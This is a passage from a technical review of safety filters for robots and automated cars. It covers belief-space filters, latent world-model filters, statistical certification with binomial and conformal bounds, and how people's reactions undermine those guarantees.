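Hu and colleagues do not say that they used only safe starting states. Even an exact policy can fail from a start where the person can force a collision. When Hu later sampled 20,000 starts from within the learned safe set, with a small extra margin, BeliefSF failed in 2.2% of runs. Unsafe starts therefore probably account for some of its earlier 5.7% failure rate. They could account for a larger share of the worst-case policy's failures, because fewer states are safe when the person may use every type's actions.

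The reach-avoid game is another possible cause. If the car stops 20 metres short of its target and stays there, it may score −20. If it hits the person with a margin of −1 and then reaches the target, it scores −1. So if the person can block the road indefinitely, even an exact policy may collide rather than stop, depending on how the designer scales the two margins. The learned worst-case policy more often stopped, with 62.3% of its trials timing out. In one run that Hu and colleagues describe, the person moved to the middle of the road and the car waited.

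Approximation error still seems to explain much of the worst-case policy's failure rate. With noisily rational people, the belief-space policy failed in 0.5% of scenarios, so nearly all of those scenarios could end safely, yet the worst-case policy failed about ten times as often. Perhaps the worst-case policy was harder to train because its opponent was so strong that most actions looked equally bad, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

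The exact solutions show that guarding against fewer actions is less safe. The comparison doesn't contradict this, because it is between two trained policies, and a policy that is safer in theory can turn out less safe after training.

### A trajectory predictor in place of Bayes' rule

Hu and colleagues also applied the method to an intersection where an automated car meets an oncoming driver. The robot's belief comes from Motion Transformer, a neural network that takes the last 1.1 seconds of traffic and predicts 64 possible paths for the other car over the next eight seconds, each with a probability. A simple controller computes the acceleration and steering angle needed to follow each path. The information state has 200 numbers, eight for the physical state and three for each path: the acceleration, the steering angle and the probability.

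Each path takes the place of a type. Its control set allows the acceleration to differ from the predicted value by up to 2 metres per second squared and the steering angle by up to 0.1 radians. This set covers at most 8% of the acceleration and steering combinations open to the other car. The program merges overlapping paths and ignores those with a probability below 0.05, so at most 20 can remain.

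Motion Transformer predicts a new set of paths at every step, so a predicted path does not persist as a pedestrian or a Segway rider does. The predictions also depend on the recent history of the traffic, which means that two encounters with the same current information state can lead to different next beliefs. The proof for the exact game assumes that the current information state and the players' actions determine the next information state. It would therefore not apply here even if the networks solved the equation perfectly.

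The robot's actor processes each predicted path separately and combines the results by taking the largest value of each feature, so the order of the paths doesn't matter. The person's actor also receives the robot's action as input. It chooses one of the paths and an action from that path's control set, so the action stays within the inferred bound. One critic covers the road edges and the target, and a second covers the interaction with the other car. The second can only make the robot's estimated outcome worse, because leaving the road is a failure whatever the other driver does.

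Hu and colleagues first trained Motion Transformer on the whole Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. They then trained the robot's actor and the road critic without considering collisions, which they found necessary to keep the later training stable. After that, they added the other driver, with random starting states and random actions within the bound.

In the main example, the other car suddenly turned left. The belief-space policy had kept its speed low in case this happened, and it passed safely. A worst-case policy also passed safely but made sharper evasive moves. A planner that only updated its route with each new prediction crashed. In two more examples, one with a left turn and one with a merging car, the belief-space policy succeeded, the worst-case policy left the road, and the planner crashed again. In scenes with three cars, the belief-space policy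 treated whichever car was nearest as the adversary.

Hu and colleagues did all of this at one intersection, with target and failure sets they designed by hand. They present individual runs and do not report failure rates for this case, so the examples show that the method can work with a modern predictor but not how safe it is. They also say they cannot give a theoretical guarantee for a policy trained this way.

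### Filters on learned states

In the intersection example, the robot still had both cars' positions. Latent safety filters don't need them. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a world model predicts how an action will change it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) solves the discounted safety equation on these latent states. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or unsafe replaces the hand-written margin, so the filter can treat a spill as a failure, which would be hard to express using positions and speeds. The paper's equation has no opponent and averages over the outcomes the world model predicts.

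For a simple simulated car, the latent filter recognised unsafe states almost as accurately as one trained on the car's true position and heading. A robot arm could use such a filter to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. But Nakamura and colleagues point out that any assurance holds only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

A belief covers types that the designer has listed, so the robot can at least be unsure which one applies, but a latent state may leave out something important altogether. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, using a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. It did so in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, but failed to lift the pan in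 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

They then trained another world model that took only ordinary images as input but had to predict the thermal ones as well. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it timed the intervention less precisely, acting earlier and at more varied temperatures than the filter with the thermal camera.

In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Using only ordinary images, the world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues corrected this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that here set the filter's threshold from recorded spills, aiming to miss about 12% of spills. The camera-only filter and one with a touch sensor then each let the arm spill in 14% of trials with a full bottle. But when the bottle was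 empty, the camera-only filter allowed only 18% of the harmless pours, compared with 60% for the filter with touch. The new threshold made the camera-only filter safer, but the filter still could not tell whether the bottle was full, so it had to refuse most pours.

A latent can also lack information that is visible in the image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares two filters in a simulation of a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. One filter uses the planner's latent, and the other has a separate encoder trained only to predict safety. Both filters have thresholds set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

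| | Planner's latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, if the block caused the danger | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 72% |

The planner's latent did not encode the block's position. Its filter was therefore too cautious overall, yet it still missed many of the dangers the block caused, even though its overall miss rate was on target. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, but their result shows that a filter can have an acceptable average miss rate and still miss many dangers of a particular kind.

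A latent with the right information is still of limited use if the world model predicts badly. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch, which was absent from the training data. One earlier filter checked for disagreement among several learned models, but the models all made similar wrong predictions, and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal compare each predicted latent with the one that the encoder computes from the next image. Their filter considers a range of latents around the next prediction, widens that range when recent errors are larger, and uses the lowest value in it. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter similarly became more cautious when a person's behavior no longer fit its model. The car with Cao and Bansal's filter avoided the obstacle. In tests with a real arm throwing a tomato into a bin, where the world model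 received delayed images, the best earlier filter prevented half as many failed throws as theirs. But their filter becomes more cautious only after observing an error, and they give no formal guarantee that it will do so in time.

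## Certifying a learned filter from simulated runs

Any guarantee for a learned filter has to come from checking it after training. For small systems, a program can check every state. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) train a network to approximate the value function for an object with only a position and a speed. A solver then searches for states where the network violates the value function's equation by more than a set tolerance, and any it finds are used in further training. Once the solver proves that none are left, the learned value is within $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 (T-t)$ of the exact one everywhere. Here $\epsilon_1$ is the tolerance at the final time $T$, and $\epsilon_2$ is the tolerance on the equation before then.

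In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixed fallback policy never leaves the learned safe set, and they use the result as a filter on a small racing car. The proof covers a neural network model of the car, so it holds for the real car only if the model is exact. Verification is also NP-hard and can require prohibitive computation as networks grow. BeliefSF would be much harder to verify, because its state has 18 numbers and a proof would also have to cover the person's actions and the belief update.

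Hu instead uses simulated runs to estimate how often the filter fails. This scales to large systems, but it bounds an average failure rate and does not rule out failure from any particular state.

### From a count of failures to a bound

The method comes from Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. They draw $N$ random starting states from the learned safe set, the states with $V \ge \delta$. They then simulate the system from each start for a fixed time under the learned policy and count the $k$ runs that end in failure. Finally, they choose a violation probability $\epsilon$ for which

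$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-j}\,\epsilon^{j} \le \beta.$$

With confidence $1-\beta$, a new start drawn in the same way then leads to failure with probability at most $\epsilon$.

The sum is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if each run fails with probability $\epsilon$. If the true failure probability were higher, so few failures would be even less likely. The bound is therefore wrong only if the sample contains unusually few failures, which happens with probability at most $\beta$.

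If no run fails, only the first term of the sum is left:

$$(1-\epsilon)^N \le \beta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}.$$

For $\beta = 10^{-5}$ and $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, this gives 11,508 clean runs. If one run fails, the same certificate takes about 14,200 runs. Raising the confidence by lowering $\beta$ to $10^{-16}$, the value that Lin and Bansal use in their case studies, takes only 3.2 times as many clean runs, but certifying a failure probability $\epsilon$ ten times lower takes about ten times as many.

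An earlier method by Lin and Bansal could certify only sets in which no sampled run failed, so a few errors in the network could force the designer to give up a large part of the safe set. Allowing some failures avoids this. In a simulation of three cars avoiding one another, lowering the certified safety from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified set by 45%.

### A dispute about the proof

Lin and Bansal derive the bound in two ways, one of which uses conformal prediction, and Hu follows that derivation. Conformal prediction first gives each run a score, higher for worse runs. Suppose 99 runs have scores and a new run comes from the same source. Each of the 100 runs is equally likely to be the worst, so the new run has a 1% chance of being worse than all the others. The argument requires no knowledge of how the robot or the person behaves.

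That 1% is an average over the sets of 99 runs that the designer might have drawn. For the set actually drawn, the probability may be higher, and it exceeds 3% for about one set in twenty. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) therefore introduced a guarantee with two numbers, an error rate and the confidence that a particular set achieves it. The confidence comes from the same binomial sum.

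In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that Lin and Bansal's use of this guarantee cannot certify safety. The designer has to fix the error level before looking at the data, but Lin and Bansal set it to $(k+1)/(N+1)$ after counting the failures. Hu's proof takes the same step.

Coppola and Mazo also point out that conformal prediction predicts the next run's outcome, which is easier to get right than a bound on the failure rate. When many sampled runs fail, the method predicts that the next one will be "safe or unsafe", which is always correct. These uninformative predictions count towards the stated confidence, so the method can be right as often as promised even when the true failure rate is above the supposed bound.

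The bound follows from the binomial sum in the previous subsection, without conformal prediction. Statisticians have used this argument since Clopper and Pearson published their confidence interval in 1934. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, agree that the conformal derivation is wrong and obtain the same formula from the holdout method, which tests a finished model on fresh samples. They also repair the conformal proof by making it hold for every possible $k$ at once, which means replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/(N+1)$. Hu's two main results, certified safety of 97.34% and 99.21%, remain valid as binomial bounds, but the repaired conformal proof would lower them to about 97.1% and about 99.1%.

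### Certifying BeliefSF directly

Hu first applies the method unchanged to BeliefSF and calls this DirectCP. Each sampled start now includes the robot's belief as well as the physical state. The car drives with its task controller behind the filter, and the person follows a fixed adversarial policy that Hu trained beforehand. Each run lasts ten seconds.

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10^{-5}$, 438 of 20,000 runs failed, a rate of 2.19%. The binomial bound on the failure rate is 2.66%, so the certified safety is 97.34%.

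Hu also counted the runs in which the inference failed, meaning the person at some point acted outside the inferred control bound. The failure rates in the table come from these counts.

| Inference | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Wrong at some point | 475 | 338 | 71.2% |

About 2.4% of the runs produced 77% of the failures. Wrong inference may not have caused all 338, because in some of these runs the person may have left the bound only when a collision was already unavoidable. But the failure rates differ so much that the inference hypothesis clearly matters in practice as well as in the proof.

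The other 100 failures happened even though the person stayed within the bound. An exact value function would have prevented them, so they must come from errors in the learned value function or the fallback.

The designer can certify a higher level of safety by raising $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.7$, DirectCP certifies 98.7%. But the safe set shrinks, because the filter rejects every start with a learned value between 0.1 and 0.7, including those where the robot would have inferred the person's actions correctly. The value function poorly predicts where inference fails, because the simulated person stayed within the inferred control bound during training.

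A designer who tries several values of $\delta$ and keeps the one with the best result is more likely to be misled by a lucky sample. The probability that at least one of $m$ certificates is wrong can be as high as $m\beta$. At $\beta = 10^{-5}$ this hardly matters, since even 100 attempts leave a confidence of 99.9%.

Another option is to change the threshold while the robot is running. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares the learned value at each state with the value after the next observation and adjusts the filter's threshold according to the difference. Its guarantee limits the average rate of actions that the learned value function classifies as unsafe. It does not directly limit collisions, because the function may classify a dangerous action as safe.

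### Certifying only where inference should work

Most failures occurred when the inference was wrong, so Hu proposes the Joint Inference-Safety Test (JIST), which predicts where the inference will fail and excludes those starting points from the certificate.

The method needs an inference score $h_L(z)$, a function that is zero or positive if the robot's inference should be reliable from information state $z$. In the crossing scene, this is a classifier that outputs 1 or −1. To train it, Hu simulated runs from a million random starts and labelled each start by whether the person stayed within the inferred control bound for the whole run. On 200,000 further starts, the classifier rejected 4.67% and misclassified 0.92%. A classifier that accepted every start would have misclassified between 3.75% and 5.59% of them.

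A designer could also build the score from the confidence that many trajectory predictors already output. Hu requires only that the score measure the quality of the inference and not depend on the safety filter.

The trusted inference region is the part of the learned safe set that the score accepts:

$$\Omega_{\delta|h} = \{\, z : V(z) \ge \delta,\ h_L(z) \ge 0 \,\}.$$

JIST draws its $N$ starts from this region and otherwise follows DirectCP, using the same simulation, count and binomial bound. The count includes every collision, even those that follow a wrong inference.

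The certificate is therefore valid even if the classifier is wrong. If the classifier accepts many starts where inference fails, more of the sampled runs end in collisions and the certified safety is lower. If it rejects too many good starts, the certificate covers fewer situations. The designer only has to stop changing the classifier before drawing the certificate's samples.

At the start of an encounter, the robot checks whether its information state is in the trusted inference region. If it is, the robot uses BeliefSF as usual. Otherwise, it either does not use the filtered policy or switches to a more conservative filter certified safe for that state. In assisted driving, the first option means handing control back to the driver. Hu leaves the choice of fallback filter to the designer.

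The certificate covers the first ten seconds of an encounter. Hu suggests repeating the check during longer encounters. But the states a car reaches after ten seconds may be distributed differently from the random starting states, so the certified failure probability does not automatically apply to the next ten seconds. The car may also be outside the region when the driver has no time to take over.

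### Fewer failures of both kinds

With the same $\delta$, $\beta$ and number of runs, JIST certified 99.21%.

| | DirectCP | JIST |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures with wrong inference | 338 | 101 |
| Failures with correct inference | 100 | 6 |
| All failures | 438 | 107 |
| Certified safety | 97.34% | 99.21% |

JIST's result at $\delta = 0.1$ is better than DirectCP's at $\delta = 0.7$. Hu reports an advantage of one to two percentage points at low to moderate $\delta$.

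Even with the classifier, 101 of the 107 failed runs (94%) involved wrong inference, compared with 77% for DirectCP. If a better classifier had also rejected those 101 starts, leaving six failures in 20,000 runs, the certified safety would have been about 99.88%.

Failures with correct inference also fell, from 100 to 6, which is harder to explain. The classifier learned only to predict whether the inference would hold, and it accepts about 95% of random starts, so one would expect most of these failures to remain. Instead, they fell by a larger proportion than the failures with wrong inference. Part of JIST's gain therefore comes from something other than avoiding wrong inference. Hu does not explain what, and the published counts are not enough to identify it.

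Hu also compares how many starts the two methods reject when they certify the same level of safety. DirectCP needs a higher $\delta$ to match JIST, and with that $\delta$ it rejected many more starts than JIST across 20,000 random trials. JIST's rejection rate was as low as the rate at which the classifier predicted false inference, which was 4.67% in the earlier test.

### Why a smaller certified set can be worth it

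JIST raises the certified safety of BeliefSF by using a classifier to exclude many of the dangerous starts from the set the certificate covers. It leaves the value function, the fallback and the inference unchanged, so BeliefSF is no safer from any given start.

By a rough calculation, BeliefSF would fail in more than a third of the runs that begin at the starts the classifier rejects. If the classifier rejects 4.67% of the starts in the learned safe set, as it did in the test on random starts, about 930 of DirectCP's 20,000 starts would lie outside the trusted inference region. At JIST's failure rate, about 100 of the runs from the remaining 19,070 or so starts would fail. That leaves about 340 of DirectCP's 438 failures for the 930 rejected starts.

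The whole system becomes safer only if the robot handles the rejected starts with something safer than BeliefSF. A fallback that fails in fewer than a third of those runs would be enough. Even a very cautious fallback would reduce the robot's average speed only slightly, because it would control only about one encounter in twenty. A driver who takes over may be safer still, but the risk would then depend on the driver, and the certificate would not cover it.

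DirectCP and JIST both shrink the certified set, but they remove different starts. DirectCP raises $\delta$, which removes the starts with the lowest learned values, and many of these would have ended safely. JIST removes starts where the robot is likely to misjudge the person. In Hu's benchmark, JIST removes far fewer starts for the same certified safety, so the filter can remain in use in more encounters.

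The advantage depends on inference errors being rare, predictable and the cause of most failures. If the learned filter often failed even when the inference was correct, removing the inference failures would make little difference. If inference failed almost everywhere, the trusted region would be too small to be useful. Hu suggests measuring the reliability of the inference separately before choosing between the two methods.

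The comparison also gives JIST more data. Both methods use 20,000 runs for the certificate, but JIST's classifier needed a million simulated starts beforehand. A designer could use that many runs to improve the value function instead. Lin and Bansal improve theirs by retraining the value network on the simulated outcomes. In one test, where a rocket had to land while avoiding no-go zones, they could not certify any part of the original safe set at 99.99%, but they could certify a sizeable part after retraining. Hu does not test whether DirectCP with a retrained value function would match JIST, or whether a classifier trained to predict collisions directly would do better than one that predicts inference failures.

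### An average over the tested conditions

The figure of 99.21% means that, with 99.999% confidence, at most 0.79% of new ten-second simulations would fail. This applies only if the starts are drawn from the trusted inference region in the same way as in the test, with the same task controller and the same policy for the person. By contrast, the guarantee for the exact game covers every start in the safe set, every task controller and every action within the inferred control bound, for all future time.

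The certified probability is an average over starts, so it can be high even when a small group of starts has a high risk of failure. DirectCP certified 97.34% for a set that included the 475 runs with wrong inference, most of which failed. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, notes that no method can guarantee the target rate at every individual input from a finite sample without further assumptions. The average still limits the size of a high-risk group. If at most 0.79% of all runs fail, no more than about 1.6% of the starts can have a failure probability of 50% or higher.

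The average failure rate also depends on the mix of starting states. If inference failed ten times as often on some road as in Hu's DirectCP test, and the filter's failure rates with correct and wrong inference stayed the same, nearly a quarter of runs would involve wrong inference and the filter would fail in about 17% of all runs. A designer who knows what traffic to expect can choose starting states to match it, but a random sample of a simulator's state space need not match the traffic on any road.

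Certifying smaller regions separately would show more about where the risk lies. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) do this for a simulated racing drone in *From Global to Local*. The drone's learned policy has one certificate for a large region, and during flight the program tries to certify additional smaller regions near its edge. If the drone leaves all the certified regions, another controller steers it back. To certify regions quickly enough during flight, they use only 158 samples per certificate and accept a violation probability of 10%. Lowering that probability to 0.1% at Hu's confidence level would take at least 11,508 runs per region. Smith and colleagues also state that their bounds apply to the states they sampled, which are distributed differently from the states the drone meets in flight.

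The test uses one fixed task controller. A new controller may lead the car into different states, so an engineer who replaces the controller has to run the 20,000 simulations again. This is still much less work than training a new filter.

Because runs are limited to ten seconds, a run can count as safe even if it ends just before an unavoidable collision. Hu mentions a stricter test that would count a run as a failure as soon as it left the learned safe set. This would catch such endings if the value function classed them as unsafe, but it would also count harmless runs as failures when the value dropped only briefly.

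The person's policy is also fixed. Training it as an adversary makes the test demanding, but a different adversary might expose weaknesses that this one does not, and more runs against the same policy would not reveal them. Lin and Bansal likewise leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

All of these figures also depend on the simulator's accuracy. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) explicitly assumes that the simulator exactly represents the random behaviour the robot will meet in use. Engineers can measure how a car brakes and correct the simulator if it is wrong. Checking a simulated person is much harder, especially since real people may change their behaviour in response to the filter.

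## When people depart from the assumptions or react to the robot

The belief-space guarantee depends on the inference hypothesis, the assumption that the person's next action always lies in the inferred control bound. When Hu and colleagues let the simulated person violate this assumption, the belief-space policy's failure rate in the full crossing scene rose from 5.7% to 36.4%.

### Why people leave the bound

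One reason is that the designer's list of types is incomplete. In the invented example, no listed type could cross at +6 metres per second, as the cyclist did. Lowering the belief threshold does not help, because even at zero the filter guards only against listed types. The worst-case policy of Hu and colleagues has the same gap, because it guards against every type on the list but not every action a person could physically take.

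The designer may also have made a type's action set too small. In the example, pedestrians are assumed to move at no more than 2 metres per second, but one might run towards the car's path at 3. This error does no harm while the filter also guards against a Segway rider, who can reach 8, but it matters once the robot rules out the possibility that the person is a rider. A worst-case filter never rules that out, so the error might never show up there. A designer who switches to a belief-space filter therefore has to check each type's action set separately.

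Even if the list and the action sets are right, the robot may recognise a person's type too late, and a biased prior makes the delay longer. Suppose a goal starts with a probability of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.05. The filter begins to guard against that goal only after the robot has seen behaviour about five times as probable under that goal as under the alternatives. With an even prior over nine goals, the goal would start at about 0.11, so the filter would guard against it from the start.

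The car's own actions can also lead it to a wrong inference. When a car approaches and brakes, a rider may stop to see what it will do. The likelihood in the crossing scene doesn't depend on the car, so the car treats standing still as evidence that the person is a pedestrian. The filter may then rule out a rider and let the car go, perhaps just as the rider decides to go too. A better likelihood would include the car's motion, but the designer would need to know how riders respond to cars.

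### Trials outside the bound

In the simplified crossings, the belief-space policy guarded against types with a belief of at least 0.2, but Hu and colleagues let the person use the actions of any type with a belief of at least 0.05. In the full scene, they used the same adversary as before but no longer projected its actions onto the inferred control bound. The table shows failure rates over 1,000 trials. For the full scene, the share of trials that failed or timed out is in parentheses.

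| Policy | Simplified, within bound | Simplified, bound broken | Full scene, within bound | Full scene, bound broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable type | 11% | 16.4% | 40.7% (40.7%) | 62.5% (62.5%) |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 3.7% | 31.2% (39.5%) | 51.3% (53.6%) |
| Worst case | 0% | 0% | 22.3% (84.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) |
| Belief-space | 0% | 3.3% | 5.7% (5.9%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |

The worst-case policy still had no failures in the simplified crossings, because its bound included everything the person could do. The belief-space policy averaged 4.81 seconds, compared with 6.26 for the worst-case policy, but failed in 33 of the 1,000 trials. It was hardly safer than the contingency policy, which failed in 37 trials and took about a third of a second longer. A belief-space policy with a threshold of 0.05 would have covered this person, but Hu and colleagues give results only for 0.2.

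The drawback of permissiveness is clearest in the full scene. The belief-space policy finished safely in 63.6% of trials and failed in the other 36.4%, meaning that the car hit the person or left the road. The worst-case policy finished safely in 15.6%, failed in 8.1%, and timed out in 76.3%. A timeout only loses time, so the belief-space policy's higher completion rate does not make up for its extra failures.

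The worst-case policy failed less often when the person had more freedom. A perfect adversary would never do worse with more freedom, because it could ignore the extra options, so this adversary must be imperfect. It was trained against the belief-space policy in a simulator that always corrected its forbidden actions. An adversary trained without that correction might make the belief-space policy fail in more than 36.4% of trials.

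Which policy is safer overall depends on how many people break the bound. Suppose most people behave like the noisily rational ones in the earlier test, where the belief-space policy failed in 0.5% of trials and the worst-case policy in 5.2%, and the rest behave like the unrestricted adversary. The belief-space policy is then safer as long as fewer than about one person in seven behaves like the adversary. But the worst-case policy in this comparison was learned and performed poorly. The exactly solved worst-case policy never failed in the simplified crossings, whether or not people broke the bound, so in those crossings the belief-space policy is less safe if even a few people break it.

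### A robot that expects nobody to cross

The person also broke the bound in the run mentioned earlier, in which Hu and colleagues started the robot car 92% sure that the person would not cross the road. Six seconds in, the person was heading down the road, and the filter had discarded all the goals on the upper side. The person then abruptly turned back towards one of those goals, which broke the inference hypothesis. The car's inference soon restored two of the discarded goals, and the car proceeded cautiously and passed safely.

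From the same start, the most-probable-type policy hit the person after 6.2 seconds and the contingency policy after 6.7. The worst-case policy stopped and ran out of time. The run shows that the belief-space policy can recover from a broken bound when the car still has room to react, but it is a single example, and the 36.4% failure rate shows that recovery is far from certain.

### Why interaction undermines a statistical guarantee

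The exact game's guarantee still holds when a person reacts to the robot, as long as the reaction stays within the inferred control bound. Statistical guarantees are more fragile. Conformal prediction requires the test runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

Many planners use conformal prediction to set a safety distance. The designer measures how far people stray from their predicted paths, finds the distance that covers, say, 90% of cases, and makes the robot stay at least that far from the predicted paths. But this changes how the robot drives and therefore how people respond, so the measured errors no longer describe their behavior. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and gives the example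 of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not if the car accelerated.

Hu assumes that the actions of the robot and the person do not change the distribution of trajectories, and acknowledges that this may be false when the filter strongly influences the person. The binomial bound requires a weaker assumption. Hu simulates the test runs with the filter on and with a person whose policy responds to the current situation, so the failure count already includes that person's reactions. The bound stops applying if the designer later changes the filter, or if real people react differently from the simulated one. For example, pedestrians might learn over several months that cars with the filter always yield, and start stepping out sooner.

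### Recalibrating as people respond

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the safety radius in rounds. In round $j$, the car plans its route with radius $r_j$ around the person's predicted path. After many runs, the designer computes $q_j$, the radius that would have been large enough for that plan. The next radius must also allow for the person's reaction to the next plan:

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + L\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert.$$

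Here $\pi_j$ is the car's planned sequence of controls, and $L$ limits how far the person's path can shift when those controls change. The new plan itself depends on the new radius. If it changes smoothly with the radius, the last term is at most $\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|$ for some number $\kappa$. When $q_j$ is smaller than $r_j$, the smallest radius that is sure to be large enough is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa\, r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

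In a simulation with a quadcopter flying among five others, the radius started at 8 metres, the first measurement gave 1.31 metres, and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6 = 3.82$ metres. By the fifth update, it was about 1 metre.

With the settings used, the method guarantees after each update, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of new runs will be safe, provided the planner can find a route that respects the new radius. The designer must already know a safe starting radius, and $\kappa$ must be below 1 for the formula to work. The proof that the radius settles requires $\kappa$ to be below one third, so it does not cover the quadcopter test, although the radius settled there too.

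The limit $L$ is the hardest requirement to meet with people. A tiny difference in the car's speed may determine whether a pedestrian waits or goes, so a very small change in the plan can shift their path by several metres. A switching filter makes the robot's actions similarly sensitive, because a slight change in $\delta$ can replace the task controller's action with full braking.

In a second simulation, a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, contrary to the robot's prediction. The method kept the pedestrian's path inside the predicted region at the target rate of 90%. That rate fell to near zero when the designer calibrated only once, and also in the early rounds when the designer recalibrated without the extra term for reactions, though in that case it later recovered.

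These coverage failures did not necessarily involve collisions, because the pedestrian left the predicted region by moving away from the car. In the quadcopter test, all four methods avoided every collision because the other quadcopters had learned to keep clear. The experiments therefore show that the stated coverage holds, but provide less evidence about whether the method prevents accidents.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate repeatedly but do not add a term for the next reaction. They blend each new radius with the previous one and continue until the radius hardly changes. Their guarantee applies only once the radius has settled. The proof that it settles requires each change in the radius to cause a smaller change in the next one.

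Tests of the method used simulated vehicles that avoided one another. The table compares one large calibration with several smaller ones that used the same total number of calibration runs. One version also retrained the predictor each time.

| Test | Method | Positions outside predicted region | Collisions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles (target at most 15%) | One calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
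| | Repeated calibration | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles (target at most 10%) | One calibration | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| | Repeated calibration | 11.03% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too optimistic with three. A designer therefore cannot assume that ignoring reactions makes the filter cautious. Repeated calibration without retraining still slightly missed its target with three vehicles. When Binny and Dixit ran that version for more rounds, the radius began to change again after appearing to settle.

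Hu suggests both methods as ways to extend the certificate for BeliefSF, but neither has been combined with it yet. Both methods calibrate a distance around a predicted path, whereas Hu counts failures of the whole filtered system. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) takes the approach that gives a guarantee after each update and extends it to teams of cooperating robots. These robots share measurements and follow known control policies, so their reactions are easier to bound than those of strangers at a crossing.

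People may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as dense traffic or poor visibility. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) handle such changes in *When Environments Shift* by measuring a relevant condition while the robot is running. A generative model then produces prediction errors typical of that condition, and the planner adds a margin for errors in the generative model. In ten simulated traffic settings, this kept coverage at the 90% target with almost no collisions. The method does not account for people's reactions to the robot, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work.

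### Thresholds that adapt during the drive

ACoFi, the adaptive-threshold filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, predicts a lower limit for the next safety value and counts an error if the value computed from the next observation falls below it. It then updates a number $\alpha_t$ that controls how cautious the next limit is:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

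Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ is the learning rate, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious. Each step without an error raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01, so four such steps offset one error.

Over a long run, the average error rate approaches the target, even if the system's behaviour changes. But if $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, the average after $T$ steps can still differ from the target by up to $17/T$. In a ten-second encounter with ten decisions per second, up to 37% of the predicted limits could be wrong without contradicting the theorem. After 1,000 steps, the maximum is about 22%.

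The theorem does not restrict when the errors occur, so they could all come at the moment someone steps into the road. It also does not guarantee that the fallback is safe. The paper calls the result a "soft safety guarantee".

In one test, a simulated car drove past two fixed obstacles while random disturbances affected its steering. Out of about 606 steps per run, the learned value was below the chosen limit on an average of 4.8 steps with a fixed threshold and 1.7 with ACoFi. The fallback was in control for 18 steps with the fixed threshold and 26 with ACoFi. In a harder task with image input, the strictest version of ACoFi reduced the number of steps below the limit from 140 to 20 per thousand. The car reached 0.80 goals per run with this version, 1.16 with the fixed threshold, and 5.92 without a filter.

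Neither test included people. ACoFi can learn from repeated errors with a common cause, such as a slippery road, and apply the adjustment to later tasks. But different people may cause different errors, and if a rider dashes only once, ACoFi adjusts only after the dash.

### From an adversary to ordinary people

Hu expects people who are less adversarial than the test adversary to cause no more failures than it does. In the earlier trials in the full scene, this held for the belief-space and worst-case policies. But the most-probable-type and contingency policies failed more often with noisily rational people than with the adversary that ignored the robot's belief.

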